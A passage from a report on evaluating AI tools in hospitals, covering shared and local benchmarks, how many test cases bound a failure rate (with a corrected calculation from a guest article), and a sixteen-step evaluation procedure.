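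In February 2026, MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, announced a programme that could support both levels. MLCommons plans private benchmarks for developers, a risk label for people without technical training, and a framework for adapting tests to regions, languages and industries. The label would help a hospital rule out poor models, but it wouldn't show whether the hospital's own tool counts correctly, because that also depends on the prompt and the reports.

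Shared tests are especially useful for severe failures that are uncommon, since one hospital rarely has enough cases to find them. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results. They should also compare results by hospital, because a tool that fails on one laboratory's format might look safe in the combined figures.

Local tests can become shared ones over time. If several hospitals independently report that the tool confuses polyps with adenomas, benchmark organisers have good reason to test for that error. Each hospital should keep some cases unpublished, because developers may train future models on the public ones.

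### How many cases are enough

The formula for the chance of missing a rare need also gives the chance of missing a rare failure. If a tool fails on 1 percent of cases, the probability that it passes 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So after 300 cases without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For other sample sizes, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

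| Independent cases, none failing | Upper limit on the failure rate (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9 percent |
| 100 | 3.0 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

One failure in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. Even 1 percent may be too high for a severe error, since a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year could have up to 100 bad ones.

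A guest article in the pilot's main report, by Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gets this arithmetic wrong. According to the article, about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 0.01 percent failure with 99.99 percent confidence. The actual probability of seeing at least one such failure is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

For 99.99 percent confidence, the evaluator would need ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 92,000 prompts. The mistake matters because an evaluator who ran only 10,000 would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the problem. The corrected number also strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that running huge numbers of prompts blindly isn't practical.

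These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble real use. Running one report ten times shows how much the outputs vary, but it still tests only one report. The 680 adversarial prompts for Fourtitude's chatbot, for example, came from only 68 originals. If all ten versions of each original always passed or failed together, a clean result would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 4.3 percent rather than 0.4 percent. Because the prompts were attacks, neither figure would describe how often ordinary customers encounter a failure.

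The number of relevant cases may also be smaller than the total. SoftServe had about 100 reports. If only 20 of them described three or more adenomas, a perfect result on those 20 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent for these patients. The evaluator can deliberately collect more of these reports, but should then present the results for them separately.

When a hospital can't collect enough test cases because specialists have to prepare an answer for each one, it can make the tool's failures easier to catch. AI Verify Foundation suggests having the tool show the sentence behind each fact and send uncertain cases to a person. The evaluator would need to test these safeguards too, since a tool can give a wrong count with a high confidence score.

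### The full sequence

1. State which system, which deployers and which decision the evaluation is for.
2. List the needs already known from risk taxonomies, laws, benchmarks and a language model's suggestions.
3. Choose deployers from every important group, and include people who bear the system's effects.
4. Watch people work, or ask about recent cases, before showing them any list of risks.
5. Show the list, ask for concrete examples, and mark the needs that come up only then.
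6. Look for further needs through hazard analysis, incident reports and staff corrections.
7. Record each need's source, context and harm, and write it as a requirement.
8. Ask the person who raised it to correct the wording, and check it with a second person or a record.
9. Write a pass condition that two people would apply in the same way.
10. Rank the requirements by severity, then by how many people a failure would affect.
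11. Separate what all deployers share from the rules that each one sets.
12. Collect test cases, especially near important thresholds, and hold some back.
13. Revise the criteria on the remaining cases, and record the reason for every change.
14. Fix the criteria and the system, then run the held-out cases.
15. Report severe failures separately, with the number of independent cases and the limit on the failure rate.
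16. Repeat the relevant steps when the model, the prompt, the rules or the work changes.
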